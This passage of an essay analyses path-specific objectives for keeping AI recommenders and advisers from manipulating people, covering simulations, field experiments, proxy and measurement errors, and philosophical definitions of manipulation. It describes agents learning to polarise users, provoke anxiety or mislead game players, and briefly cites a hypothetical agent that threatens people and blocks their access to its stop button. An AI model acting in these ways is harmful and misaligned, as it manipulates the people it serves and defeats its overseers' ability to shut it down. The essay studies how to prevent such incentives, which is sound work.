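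They trained a Q-learning agent on five kinds of user, from strongly left to strongly right. With left-wing users, it spent about the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. It then mostly showed them right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked, and in the second half it showed them left-wing posts, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not use this strategy on centrists, whom opposing posts did not polarise. It did use it on new users whose preferences had not appeared in training.

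To see why this pays, take the strongly left-wing user, who initially clicks 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones. Suppose that each right-wing post multiplies her chance of clicking a left-wing one by 1.1, an invented figure, up to the simulation's maximum of 75%. Seven right-wing posts are enough to reach the maximum:

| Plan for 30 posts | Clicks | Clicks by her original tastes |
|---|---|---|
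| 30 left-wing | 30 × 0.4 = 12 | 12 |
| 7 right-wing, then 23 left-wing | 7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.75 ≈ 18 | 7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.4 = 9.9 |

An agent that maximises clicks polarises the user, whereas a path-specific agent that uses her original tastes does not. Showing her right-wing posts loses clicks immediately, and the path-specific agent does not count the later benefit of changing her tastes.

The two simulators therefore lead to opposite conclusions about path-specific objectives. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulator, the agent can change people only by showing them things they do not want, and it has no reason to do this once the incentive to change them is removed. In Krueger and colleagues' simulator, showing people what they already want changes them, so the agent changes them even without an incentive to do so. Whether removing the incentive is enough on a real platform depends on which of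 these cases is more common there.

Even in the favourable simulator, an agent that does not aim to influence users can still do so, because it must find out what each user likes. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared their agent with a simple policy that recommends posts at random for the first third of the session and then keeps to the source that has done best. This policy earned similar rewards without planning to polarise anyone. But about three of its ten random posts would come from the opposing side, so it would polarise users a little by accident.

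The formal definition of user tampering does not count accidental influence. A recommender "exploits" user tampering if, in some situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. A path-specific agent with fixed tastes as its baseline passes this test almost automatically, since its training simulates such a world. The agent that shows pandas when *q* is 0.55 also passes, even though it changes more than half of its users. The definition is useful for detecting an aim to influence people, but a company that only tested for tampering would not learn how much its system changed them.

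### What experiments on real platforms found

Both simulations assume how people respond to what they see. Field experiments measure it, although none of those described here used a path-specific objective.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feeds. A control group kept the platforms' own ranking, and five other groups each received a ranking that the researchers hoped would be better for society. One ranking moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up and insulting ones down. Another added news from 95 credible outlets.

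Taken together, the five rankings reduced affective polarisation, which is hostility towards the other party compared with one's own, by 0.03 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale of warmth towards each party, the gap between the parties shrank by about 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence.

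This is some evidence that partisan feelings are stable. The researchers chose posts to change those feelings for half a year, and changed them only slightly. A recommender that does not aim to change them might have less effect. But the gap had been growing by an average of 0.6 points a year over recent decades, so 1.5 points equals two and a half years of growth at that rate.

The average also gives little information about individuals. It would be 1.5 points whether everybody changed by that amount or 5% of people changed by 30 points and nobody else changed. The experiment compared one algorithm with another, so it would not detect an increase in hostility that both caused equally over the six months, or one that the platforms' ranking had caused in earlier years. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the ordinary feeds on their phones.

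Earlier results were mixed. According to a summary by Stray and colleagues, experiments on Facebook and Instagram that limited reshared posts, reduced posts from like-minded sources or restored chronological feeds had no detectable effect on polarisation. But an experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues that moved hostile posts down the feed narrowed the gap in warmth by 2.1 points in ten days. Moving such posts up had the opposite effect, according to *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025). That paper also reports its own controlled experiment, in which combining personalised rankings with rewards for engagement polarised audiences and led them to more extreme content.

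In an experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, the algorithm shifted some users' opinions but not their party loyalties, which suggests that some political preferences are more stable than others. Treating "political views" as a single delicate state, either stable or unstable, would hide this difference.

Research on YouTube has mostly found small effects. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu, Savas and colleagues ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a video site built to look like YouTube. They altered real recommendations to create one-sided "filter bubbles" and increasingly extreme "rabbit holes", and found limited effects on attitudes to policy. This supports stability over short periods, but it cannot rule out a slow change like that of the news app's user, whose taste for argument rose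 a little with every video.

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues had bots copy the viewing histories of real users. Some bots then kept copying the users, while others followed YouTube's recommendations according to fixed rules. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan content than those that kept copying users, and the difference was greatest for users who watched a lot of partisan content.

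The audit suggests that YouTube's recommender was not leading people towards partisan videos, at least in the period it covered. But the audit used bots, whose tastes a video cannot change, so it measured what the recommender offers and not how people respond. The recommender might also have already influenced users to choose partisan videos themselves, and the audit would attribute those choices to the users.

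On balance, the evidence suggests that party loyalties are stable over a few months, but it is less reassuring about opinions on current issues. Most of these studies measured political attitudes, so they provide almost no evidence about the preferences that recommenders act on most directly, such as what people enjoy watching, how long they want to watch and what they lose interest in. The longest study lasted six months, while many people have used the same platforms for over a decade.

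### Adding a penalty

If preferences are not stable enough, a designer could combine a path-specific objective with a penalty for changing people. Farquhar and colleagues did not test this combination, but the panda example suggests an advantage. Suppose that *q* is 0.55 and the designer deducts λ clicks for each user who becomes fond of pandas. When the agent shows users panda posts, 55% of them become fond of pandas.

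For an agent that maximises clicks, pandas score 2.75 − 0.55λ and cats score 0.97, so the penalty changes the agent's choice only if λ is greater than about 3.2. With a path-specific objective, pandas score 1.16 − 0.55λ, and a λ of 0.35 is enough. This objective already excludes the clicks that come from changing people, so the penalty only has to outweigh pandas' small initial advantage.

The smaller penalty also weakens the agent's incentive to reverse changes it did not cause. If the system mistakes a friend's influence for its own, getting the user to prefer cats again saves the agent about 0.35 clicks instead of 3.2. But the incentive remains, because the penalty restores the path through her preferences. The designer also has to decide again how bad a change is.

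Rules about posts could help without restoring that path. In Krueger and colleagues' simulator, interests drift faster when users see the same type of article more often, so a limit on repetition should slow the drift. Compliance with the limit depends only on what the system has shown, not on how the user has changed, so the agent gains nothing by influencing her. The limit would be less useful for posts about pandas, since a single one is enough to change someone's taste.

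### Using the objective only where stability is plausible

The other reply is to accept the limitation and use the method only for states that are stable enough. Farquhar and colleagues suggest two kinds that may be: parts of a system that engineers can isolate, such as the program that computes an agent's reward, and things that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences.

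There is a strong case that an agent will leave its reward program alone if it does not aim to influence it, because its ordinary work gives it little reason to touch the program and engineers can keep the two apart. The case is weaker for political preferences. Most people's political loyalties survive constant attempts by campaigns, newspapers and friends to change them, but those pressures often come from opposite sides and partly cancel out, whereas a personalised feed may push one person in the same direction for years. The argument also does not cover tastes that few people have tried to influence, such as a liking for videos of strangers arguing.

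A company could test stability before relying on it, using randomised trials like those suggested earlier. If it then rejected versions of its recommender that changed people too much, it would be penalising such change, but much more weakly than a penalty in training would. Training adjusts a system over millions of recommendations and can produce subtle ways of keeping a measured preference from changing. A company choosing between five versions twice a year has far less opportunity to select for such behaviour by accident.

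## What happens when the causal model of the person is wrong

A company that tests how much its recommender changes people is checking for side effects. It may take for granted that the objective works as intended and scores each post as if people's preferences had stayed at the baseline. But those scores come from a model of how people respond to posts. If the model is wrong, the agent can gain by changing people after all. Three errors can cause this:

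- Missing channel: the designer holds users' preferences fixed but forgets their moods, and a post can get more clicks by changing a mood.
- Proxy: the designer holds the right variable fixed, but the model predicts clicks from another variable that changes along with it.
- Bad measurement: the designer knows which variable to hold fixed but has only a poor measurement of it.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that incentive analysis requires the designer to know the causal relationships, but add that many of these follow directly from how the designer built the agent and its objective. This helps with the program that computes a reward, but less with a user's mind, which the designer did not build. Causal diagrams also have trouble representing relationships that change over time, so a graph that was right when a platform launched may be wrong a few years later.

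### Two models that fit the same data

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, in *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), illustrate the proxy problem with a mobile game. The game's matchmaking system picks each new player's first opponent. It can choose a stronger player with an expensive weapon, a trick described in a patent. The new player loses, concludes that the weapon was the reason, and buys one.

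Suppose a sword costs 10 and a mace costs 30, and new players know they are equally good. A player who loses to an opponent with a sword still ranks the two equally and buys the cheaper one, but a player who loses to an opponent with a mace comes to believe that maces are better and buys a mace. A system that maximises spending therefore chooses opponents with maces.

To remove this incentive, the designer scores each match by what the player would spend if she still had her original ranking of the weapons, "everything else being equal". Armstrong and Gorman's objection concerns that last phrase. Seeing an expert use a weapon also teaches the player how to use it, so the choice of opponent changes both her ranking, *R*, and her knowledge, *K*:

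| Opponent | Ranking (*R*) | Knowledge (*K*) | Player spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sword | Equal | Sword skills | 10 |
| Mace | Mace is better | Mace skills | 30 |
| Mace, with the original ranking restored | Equal | Mace skills | Never observed |

The system needs the third row to score an opponent with a mace. Two models fit the first two rows perfectly. One predicts spending from the ranking and gives 10 for the third row, so both opponents score 10 and the system gains nothing by choosing the one with the mace. The other predicts spending from knowledge and gives 30, so the opponent with the mace scores higher and the system manipulates players as if the designer had never changed the objective.

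The model does not have to rely entirely on knowledge. If it gives the second prediction a weight of only 5%, the mace scores 0.05 × 30 + 0.95 × 10 = 11, which is still higher than the sword's score.

More data from ordinary matches would not help, because every new player would belong in one of the first two rows. An experiment that changed players' rankings and knowledge separately could settle the matter, unlike in the case of a recanting witness.

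The method works in Armstrong and Gorman's other version of the game, where the expensive weapon is a flashier sword. Both opponents then teach the same skills, so knowledge does not depend on which opponent the system picks, and the model cannot use it as a substitute for the ranking.

### Why proxies are likely to be common

Armstrong and Gorman expect the same trouble whenever the variable that the designer replaces shares mutual information with one that stays free to change. In the game, for example, a player's ranking can be worked out exactly from her skills. Suppose the system starts with no data on rankings. An action that raises spending by changing the ranking usually changes knowledge in a recognisable way too, so the system will learn to associate that action and that knowledge with high spending. If the designer then supplies the rankings and has the system predict with the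 original one, the association may weaken, but Armstrong and Gorman see no general reason why it should disappear.

This is a judgment about typical cases, not a proof. If many players' rankings and knowledge had changed independently, a flexible model could learn how much each contributes to spending. Armstrong and Gorman accept that a system with enough data could estimate the missing row, but they say another problem is that the people in that row may be very unusual.

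Suppose two players in every thousand keep their original ranking after losing to a mace. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores how powerful weapons are and buys the mace because she likes how it looks. From players like her, the model would learn that people with mace skills and the original ranking spend 30. It would then apply this figure to the other 998, even if most of them would have bought a sword had their ranking stayed the same. The system would be choosing everyone's opponents based on a few unusual players. It could behave sensibly or very strangely, and the designer would not know which to expect.

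### Whether this is only a side effect

Carey and colleagues, whose design Armstrong and Gorman were criticising, had already warned that the lack of an incentive over one variable matters in practice only if no other variable acts as a proxy for it. If one does, an incentive over the proxy may lead to the same decisions.

Everitt replied to Armstrong and Gorman's post that he and his colleagues partly agreed with it. They accepted that side effects remain possible without a control incentive, especially when the variable and the reward are statistically related. In the 2021 version of their work, they renamed "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive" to make clear that the concept covers only an agent's instrumental goals. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) illustrates the distinction with dirty gym clothes, which are a side effect of exercise.

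Armstrong answered that the problem was more dangerous than that, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the variable. The game supports his point, since a system that predicts from knowledge gives every newcomer an opponent with a mace, just as a system that maximised real spending would. The theorem about incentives still holds, because the model used for scoring has no path through the changed ranking. Ward and colleagues' test for intention would not detect the problem either, since this system chooses the mace for the skills it teaches. The player still ends up with a false belief about maces and spends 20 more.

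The comparison with gym clothes also fails in one respect. Dirty clothes contribute nothing to the benefits of exercise, but the extra 20 may come from the changed ranking and be wrongly attributed to knowledge in the model.

Farquhar and colleagues discuss Armstrong and Gorman's argument as part of the stability problem, and call for research on "incentivized side-effects". But a designer can do more about the problem in the game than about an unstable preference. If rankings do drive spending, an accurate model would remove the mace's whole advantage. In the panda example, by contrast, when users started out slightly more likely to click pandas than cats, the model was already accurate and the agent still changed the users.

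### Holding more variables fixed

Koen Holtman, replying to the same post, proposed treating knowledge the same way as the ranking, so that the system scores every match as if the player still had her original ranking and knowledge. The system then has no incentive to change either. This also helps with the unlikely cases, because every player has that combination before her first match.

Each variable the designer holds fixed removes a way for the system to do its job. Some of these ways may be welcome, such as matching newcomers with opponents who teach them to play well. If the designer kept holding more variables fixed, the system would become steadily worse at raising spending. Holtman remarks that choosing opponents at random would be a simpler way to get the same result.

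He also objected that Armstrong and Gorman's graph has no direct arrow from the choice of opponent to spending, which implies that the choice affects spending only through ranking and knowledge. But an opponent who stole all of a player's possessions would make her buy replacements, whatever she believed or knew about weapons. If the replacements cost 25, then with ranking and knowledge both held fixed, opponents with swords and maces score 10 and the thief scores 25, so the system now matches newcomers with the thief.

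Another reader of Armstrong and Gorman's post warned that an arrow with no node on it can hide a variable that the agent has an incentive to control. Holtman replied that the number of nodes only reflects the chosen level of detail, since a single arrow can always replace a path through a node without changing the model's predictions. So an effect is "direct" only relative to a particular graph, in which the arrow stands for every channel that the designer did not draw separately.

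### A channel that the graph leaves out

A recommender can exploit such an arrow. Suppose a session begins with either a craft video or a distressing news story, followed by ten more posts. Neither opening changes the user's tastes. She clicks the craft video with probability 0.6 and the story with probability 0.3, but the story's headline makes her anxious even if she doesn't click. She clicks on 4 of the next ten posts if she is calm, but on 7 if she is anxious, because she keeps looking for reassurance.

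| Opening post | Actual clicks | Score with tastes held fixed | Score with tastes and mood held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craft video | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Distressing story | 7.3 | 7.3 | 4.3 |

If the designer holds only the user's tastes fixed, the agent opens with the distressing story. The proof that the agent has no incentive to change her tastes is still correct, and the problem doesn't appear in the graph because the graph has no node for mood. But a model trained on real sessions has learned that this story leads to more clicks later, and it treats those clicks as a direct effect of the post. Defining tastes narrowly therefore leaves the user's emotions unprotected.

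Leaving mood out of the graph does less damage if the simulator leaves it out too. If engineers wrote a simulator without moods by hand, the distressing story would score 4.3 and the agent would learn to open with the craft video. But if the company then kept whichever version of the agent got the most real clicks, it would again be selecting for anxious users.

An agent can also have a reason to control a variable that the designer has neutralised, because that variable helps it influence something else. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), Holtman describes an agent that makes paperclips and plans in a model where pressing its stop button has no effect on it. This removes the direct incentive to protect the button. But if the model includes realistic people, the agent may find that it can make more paperclips by threatening them, and that its threats work better if it first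 blocks their access to the button. Holtman calls this an indirect incentive. To remove it, the designer would have to change how the model represents people's reactions as well as what the button does.

The designer could instead define the delicate state broadly, as whatever explains the user's immediate choices, including her mood. A path-specific objective that held this state fixed would not reward the agent for making the user anxious. But, as in the clickbait example, it would also not penalize the agent for any loss of trust.

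### A psychological state measured badly

Farquhar and colleagues say their method is hard to use partly because psychological states, such as beliefs, are hard to observe. An inaccurate forecast of someone's preferences does not by itself restore the incentive to change them. But if the designer also uses poor measurements to learn how preferences affect clicks, the incentive can return.

In the first recommender example, 50% of users are keen on politics after seeing the political feed, compared with 20% after the apolitical one. Keen users click on 8 out of ten political posts, and mild users click on 3. With tastes held fixed at the 20% level, the political feed scores 4, below the apolitical feed's 5.

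Now suppose the platform learns users' tastes from a survey that puts a fifth of each group in the wrong category:

1. On the political feed, only 80% of the users recorded as keen really are, so they average 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 = 7 clicks. Users recorded as mild average 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.
2. On the apolitical feed, the survey records 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of users as keen.
3. The political feed's score is therefore 0.32 × 7 + 0.68 × 4 = 4.96 instead of 4.0.

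If the survey misclassifies a quarter of users, the political feed scores about 5.1 and the agent shows politics to everyone again. The score rises because the survey records many users the feed converted as mild, so their extra clicks look like a direct effect of the posts. If the survey is no better than guessing, the score is 5.5, the same as with ordinary training.

Most platforms would have to infer tastes from clicks, which makes the problem worse. In his comments on Armstrong and Gorman's post, Holtman points out that one person's clicks are rarely enough to model her original opinions accurately. The platform would have to combine data from many people, for example by sorting them into interest groups. But it would then have trouble separating the opinions a user started with from those she formed after seeing its recommendations.

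### Why optimisation finds the errors

A model that is accurate on average can still lead an agent to choose badly. Suppose the correct score for each of a thousand posts is 5, and the model scores 999 of them correctly but gives one a 7. Its average error is only 0.002, and someone choosing posts at random would pick the overrated one once in a thousand times. An agent that chooses the post with the highest score picks it every time. The more actions an agent can compare, the more likely it is to find one that the model overrates.

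The errors are also likely to favour manipulation, because the data come from a world in which changing people gets more clicks. If some of this effect enters the scores through a proxy, a missing channel or a bad survey, it raises the scores of the posts that change people most. Armstrong and Gorman similarly expect learned models to favour the actions that were best before the designer changed the objective.

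The simulation by Carroll and colleagues gives some evidence of how large such errors can be. Their learned models of users overestimated the unpenalised recommender's total score, putting it at more than twice its true value. That recommender was trained on the learned models, so it may have exploited their mistakes. But the models may also have been less accurate for a recommender that behaved unlike those in their data.

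### Tests that could reveal an error

Engineers usually test a predictor on data held out of training. Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* likewise suggests that a learned model could count as good enough if it reaches a minimum score on a benchmark that compares it with the real environment. But both models of the game would get a perfect score on a benchmark of ordinary matches. Trying random actions, as many systems do to learn about their environment, would not distinguish the models either, because a randomly chosen opponent still changes ranking and knowledge together.

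Randomised exposure is more useful for finding a missing channel. The platform could assign the craft video or the distressing story at random, survey users' tastes afterwards and count their later clicks. If the story raised later clicks from 4 to 7 without changing the measured tastes, it must have worked through something other than the measured tastes. The experiment would not show that this was mood, and it could not rule out a change in tastes that the survey missed. Interviews or a separate measure of anxiety might help with both.

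To test for a proxy, the company needs an intervention that changes one of the two variables but not the other. The game's developers could give some defeated players statistics showing that swords and maces win equally often. This should restore the original ranking without affecting the new skills. If these players then buy swords, the model based on ranking is right, and if they buy maces, the model based on knowledge is right. The developers should keep these results out of the training data so they can use them to test whether the model can predict a situation it has not seen.

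The developers could base the reward on the same intervention, using a random check like the concert robot's. Armstrong and Gorman suggest this kind of counterfactual because the designer then doesn't have to list everything that stays the same. For example, the developers could randomly choose 1% of players after their first match, show them the statistics, and reward the system only for what those players spend. If the statistics restored their ranking and ranking drives spending, the system would get no more reward for choosing opponents with maces than opponents with swords. But the system would have much less data to learn from, and if some players didn't believe the statistics, it would still gain by misleading them.

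Where no such experiment is possible, the designer can use sensitivity analysis, which asks how large an error would have to be to change the agent's choice. In the survey example, if a fraction *e* of each group ends up in the wrong category, the political feed scores

$$4 + 6e - 6e^2$$

This passes the apolitical feed's score of 5 when *e* is about 0.21. The platform therefore only needs to know whether the error rate is safely below 21%, which it could check by interviewing a sample of users at length. The same analysis is much less reassuring in the game, because the mace wins if the model puts any weight on knowledge.

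The developers could then score each opponent by the lowest prediction among the models that fit the data. The mace would score 10 and lose its advantage. This protects players only if one of the models the developers consider is right, and they may not have thought of the variable that matters. Farquhar and colleagues describe this as a problem of graph discovery. Before anyone can estimate a path-specific effect, someone has to decide which variables make up a person, and it is unclear how to make that division. They welcome early work by Carroll and colleagues on learning models of users from data. But that method represents a person by their preferences from the start and learns how those preferences change, so a designer could not use it to discover that mood and taste should be separate nodes.

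## Which kinds of influence count as manipulation

Even a designer who gave every part of a person's mind its own node would still have to decide which paths to cut. Teaching changes what someone believes, a warning changes what she fears, and flattery changes how she feels about herself and the flatterer, so all three affect her choices through her mind. Cutting every path through her mind would remove the system's incentive to teach or warn people as well as its incentive to flatter them.

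*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) mentions a program that chooses the order of a student's maths exercises. Like the tutoring system described earlier, it is useful only if it changes the student's beliefs. The designer of such a system has to label some paths through the student's mind as approved and cut the others.

### A labelled graph for a medical adviser

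Suppose a clinic trains an AI adviser to persuade patients with high blood pressure to take tablets. Its advice can affect a patient's choice along two paths:

- Advice → evidence → belief → choice. She learns what the tablets do and concludes that they would help her. The designer approves this path.
- Advice → fear → choice. The advice alarms her, and she takes the tablets to feel safe. The designer cuts this path.

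Let *B* be 1 if she understands how the tablets would help and 0 if not, and let *F* be 1 if she is frightened and 0 if calm. Suppose she starts the tablets with probability 0.1 + 0.3*B* + 0.4*F*, where the numbers are invented. The default advice is a vague leaflet that neither informs nor frightens her.

| Advice | *B* | *F* | Actual probability | Score with the fear path cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
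| Vague leaflet | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Clear table of benefits | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Story of a man's stroke at his daughter's wedding | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

An adviser trained on patients' actual choices tells the story, but a path-specific objective leads it to show the table instead. The adviser is still rewarded for changing the patient's mind, but only along the path the designer approved.

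### When the adviser intends to frighten someone

Farquhar and colleagues describe their method as creating an agent that does not intend to affect the delicate state. They take this notion of intention from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. Suppose an agent chooses action *a* over some alternatives *a′*. It intends to affect a set of variables *O* if

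$$\mathbb{E}[u(a)] \le \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}[u(a',\, O \leftarrow O_a)]$$

and no smaller part of *O* meets the same condition. The right-hand side is the value of the best alternative when the variables in *O* take the values that *a* would have given them. The example of Bob's burning garage rests on the same idea.

The adviser that tells the story meets this condition with respect to the patient's fear. The story is worth 0.5, and the best alternative, the table, is worth 0.4. But if the patient were going to be just as frightened without the story, even the leaflet would be worth 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, so the adviser would not need the story.

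The path-specific adviser doesn't intend to change the patient's fear, because fear has the same value in the scoring model whatever advice it gives. Fixing fear therefore changes nothing, so any set that meets the condition with fear in it would also meet it without fear, and fear can't belong to the smallest set. The same holds wherever the designer has removed the path that creates a control incentive. The adviser does intend to change the patient's belief, because the leaflet would be as good as the table if she were going to understand the benefits anyway.

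This is a narrow sense of "intend". Ward and colleagues, who build on the definition, note that it covers what lawyers call direct intent, which requires the agent to want the outcome. Indirect intent also covers the almost certain side effects of what an agent directly intends. If the table terrified nearly everyone who read it, an adviser that could foresee this would indirectly intend their terror, even with the fear path cut.

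### What philosophers mean by manipulation

The designer's reason for cutting the path through fear has to come from outside the graph. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts of manipulation into three rough groups.

On the first kind of account, manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be a clear case if it worked as people imagine, but few everyday tactics bypass reason so completely. A more plausible version defines manipulation as hidden influence. This covers gaslighting and misdirection but leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which their targets almost always notice. If "bypassing reason" instead includes every non-rational influence, the account covers too much. For example, it would count dressing up for a job interview as manipulation, because the impression this makes gives the interviewer little rational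 basis for a judgment.

The second kind of account treats manipulation as trickery. The manipulator leads someone into a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or too much attention to something unimportant. Iago does all of this to Othello. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes the trickery account as the most influential one but rejects it. Nagging is again a problem for the account, because a teenager can keep asking for a phone without deceiving anyone.

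The third kind of account treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Nagging is one example, and another is a doctor who makes clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. But most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that some manipulation works this way.

The adviser's designer would draw a different graph under each of these accounts. If manipulation is hidden influence, the graph needs a node for whether the patient notices what the adviser is doing. If it is trickery, the designer needs to represent fear out of proportion to the danger separately from warranted fear, and cut only the path through the disproportionate fear. If it is pressure, frightening stories may be acceptable, but the designer should cut any path through the patient's wish not to disappoint the adviser.

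Some philosophers doubt that any definition of manipulation covers every case. Anne Barnhill suggests that it is often more useful to identify what makes people object to an influence, and ask whether that feature is a problem. A designer who takes this approach can label a path without deciding whether it counts as manipulation.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

AI researchers have mostly used narrower definitions. Ward and colleagues treat manipulation as "intentional and covert influence", and argue that an agent that does not try to influence people's preferences lacks the intent that manipulation requires. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) also uses covertness to separate manipulation from persuasion. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) contrasts persuasion, which can work through reasons a person can consciously evaluate, with manipulation, which often hides the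 influencer's aims or exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues analyse manipulation in terms of four features, and find difficulties with each:

- Incentive: a system can have an incentive to manipulate people and never learn how. An untrained system with random settings could also manipulate someone by an extremely unlikely accident, without any incentive.
- Intent: researchers do not agree on how to measure it. But a definition without it would cover a system that did something covert and harmful once, while trying out actions at random.
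- Covertness: people can be unaware of how a system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or even that it is operating. It is unclear which of these matters.
- Harm: some apparent manipulation may be beneficial, such as registering people as organ donors unless they opt out. In realistic cases, people will disagree politically about which changes are harmful.

The case for path-specific objectives depends most on intent. The philosopher Michael Klenk's account of manipulation does not require an intention to mislead. In his view, a manipulator influences someone without caring whether the method reveals reasons for that person to think, feel or act as the manipulator wants.

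A path-specific recommender could still count as manipulative by Klenk's standard, because it is indifferent to how its posts change people, but it would not count as manipulative under Ward and colleagues' definition. The medical adviser comes closer to meeting Klenk's standard for non-manipulative influence, because it gets credit only when its advice works through evidence.

### Facts that travel along both paths

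Suppose the adviser truthfully tells a patient that one in five people with her readings will have a stroke within ten years if they do not take the tablets. She now understands why the tablets would help, and she is also frightened, so she starts them with probability 0.8. With the fear path cut, telling her this scores 0.4, the same as the table. The adviser may still tell her, but it gets no credit for the effect of her fear.

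However, she may be frightened because she has understood. The graph then needs an arrow from belief to fear, and the designer has two options:

1. Cut only the arrow from advice to fear. This excludes fear that comes from a grim tone or an upsetting picture, but includes fear that comes from believing the fact. The fact scores 0.8, so the adviser gains by looking for the true facts that frighten people most.
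2. Cut the arrow from belief to fear as well. The fact scores 0.4 again, but belief is now a recanting witness, with its new value for her choice and its old one for her fear, so experiments can't generally identify the score.

Neither option gives the adviser credit for showing a graphic picture of lung disease to a smoker who already knows the risks. Such pictures give him no new information, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses them as an example of influence that isn't obviously manipulative.

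A single arrow can also carry both kinds of influence. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive than if they hear that 10% die, although the two statements contain the same evidence. Suppose 80% of patients accept after the first and 60% after the second. If the graph has only one arrow from evidence to belief, the effects of the figure and its wording both travel along it, and an adviser rewarded for operations learns to talk about survival. Cutting the arrow would also remove the adviser's reason to inform patients. The designer would have to split belief into two variables, the figure the patient could repeat and the impression it leaves on her, and measure both.

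Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that intention also depends on how a model divides events into variables. In one version of the trolley problem, somebody diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop, where it hits a man and stops before it can kill five others. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person intends to hit him but not to kill him. If one variable stands for both, the person intends his death. Similarly, if the adviser's designer uses a single variable, "alarm", for understanding a danger and being frightened by it, the definition can't distinguish an adviser that warns people from one that scares them.

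Defenders of nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them, argue that the surgeon has to present the figures in some way, so deliberately choosing one way is not manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that some bumping is inevitable on a crowded train, but a passenger is still not entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door. A path-specific objective can separate unavoidable influence from influence exerted on purpose, if the designer can cut the path through the patient's impression. The adviser still has to choose a wording, which will affect the patient, but gains nothing by choosing it for that effect.

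### Three tests of legitimate influence

A designer might instead label influences with a general test. Three candidates are whether the content is true, whether the person endorses the influence later, and whether she knows how the other party is trying to influence her. These tests often disagree with one another and with common judgments:

| Case | True content? | Endorsed later? | Transparent? | Likely judgment |
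|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone describes real plane crashes to keep you off a flight | Yes | Perhaps, if you never learn why | No | Manipulative |
| A system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist | No | Yes | No | Manipulative |
| A teenager nags a parent for a phone | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | Often called manipulative |
| A novel moves its readers to tears | No | Usually | Yes | Acceptable |
| A friend uses a trick to stop someone returning to an abusive partner | No | Probably | No | Justified, but honesty would have been better |

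The plane crash example, from Carroll, Chan and colleagues, shows that true statements can manipulate people, and the novel shows that untrue statements don't always do so. The later endorsement test gives the wrong answer for Bob, and the transparency test gives the wrong answer for nagging, if nagging is manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues would not call it manipulation, because in their view a person who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Requiring an influence to pass all three tests would rule out the novel but still allow nagging if the parent was later glad to have bought the phone.

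The tests also create different incentives for an agent. A designer can require messages to be true without giving the agent a reason to influence the listener, because a message's truth doesn't depend on how it changes her. But an adviser rewarded for patients' later endorsement would gain by winning them over, since their endorsement depends on how its messages change them.

The same is true of transparency if the clinic measures it by asking patients whether they understood what the adviser was doing, because the adviser would gain by making them feel that they understood. Carroll, Chan and colleagues add that people may be mistaken about how a system works, and that the question itself may prompt them to say yes. Requiring the adviser to state its purpose at the start would avoid these problems, but patients might ignore the statement.

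Asking people for their preferences in advance also avoids rewarding the agent for influencing their answers. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month. They also propose asking users afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed, but those answers would be safer as a check on the system than as its reward.

### Whether covertness depends on the listener

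A reader of the post by Ward and colleagues objected that a recommender could not avoid "covert" influence even if its designers wanted it to. The reader argued that anything might appeal to someone's biases or emotions, so whether an influence counts as covert depends on the listener and on arbitrary social norms. The reader thought a more objective definition was possible, based on what crosses the boundary between a person and her surroundings.

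A causal model can account for some differences between listeners. The figure of one in five might inform a cardiologist but terrify an anxious patient. Path-specific effects depend on each person's responses, so an accurate model would exclude a large effect through the patient's fear and a small one through the cardiologist's. Social norms are harder to include in the model. People expect charm from a salesman but might object to the same charm from a doctor, even if it affected them in the same way.

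The design that Ward and colleagues recommend also avoids part of the problem. They define manipulation as influence that is both intentional and covert, so a designer who removes the intent does not have to decide what is covert. This works for a recommender that has no need to change its users' preferences, but not for a tutor or medical adviser, whose purpose is to change beliefs. Whether such a system manipulates people then depends on whether its influence is covert, and Carroll, Chan and colleagues doubt that anyone can say, independently of context, how much a person must know for an influence to be overt.

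Some researchers have proposed treating all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it does harm. That definition would avoid these distinctions, but it would count both the maths program and the flatterer as manipulative.

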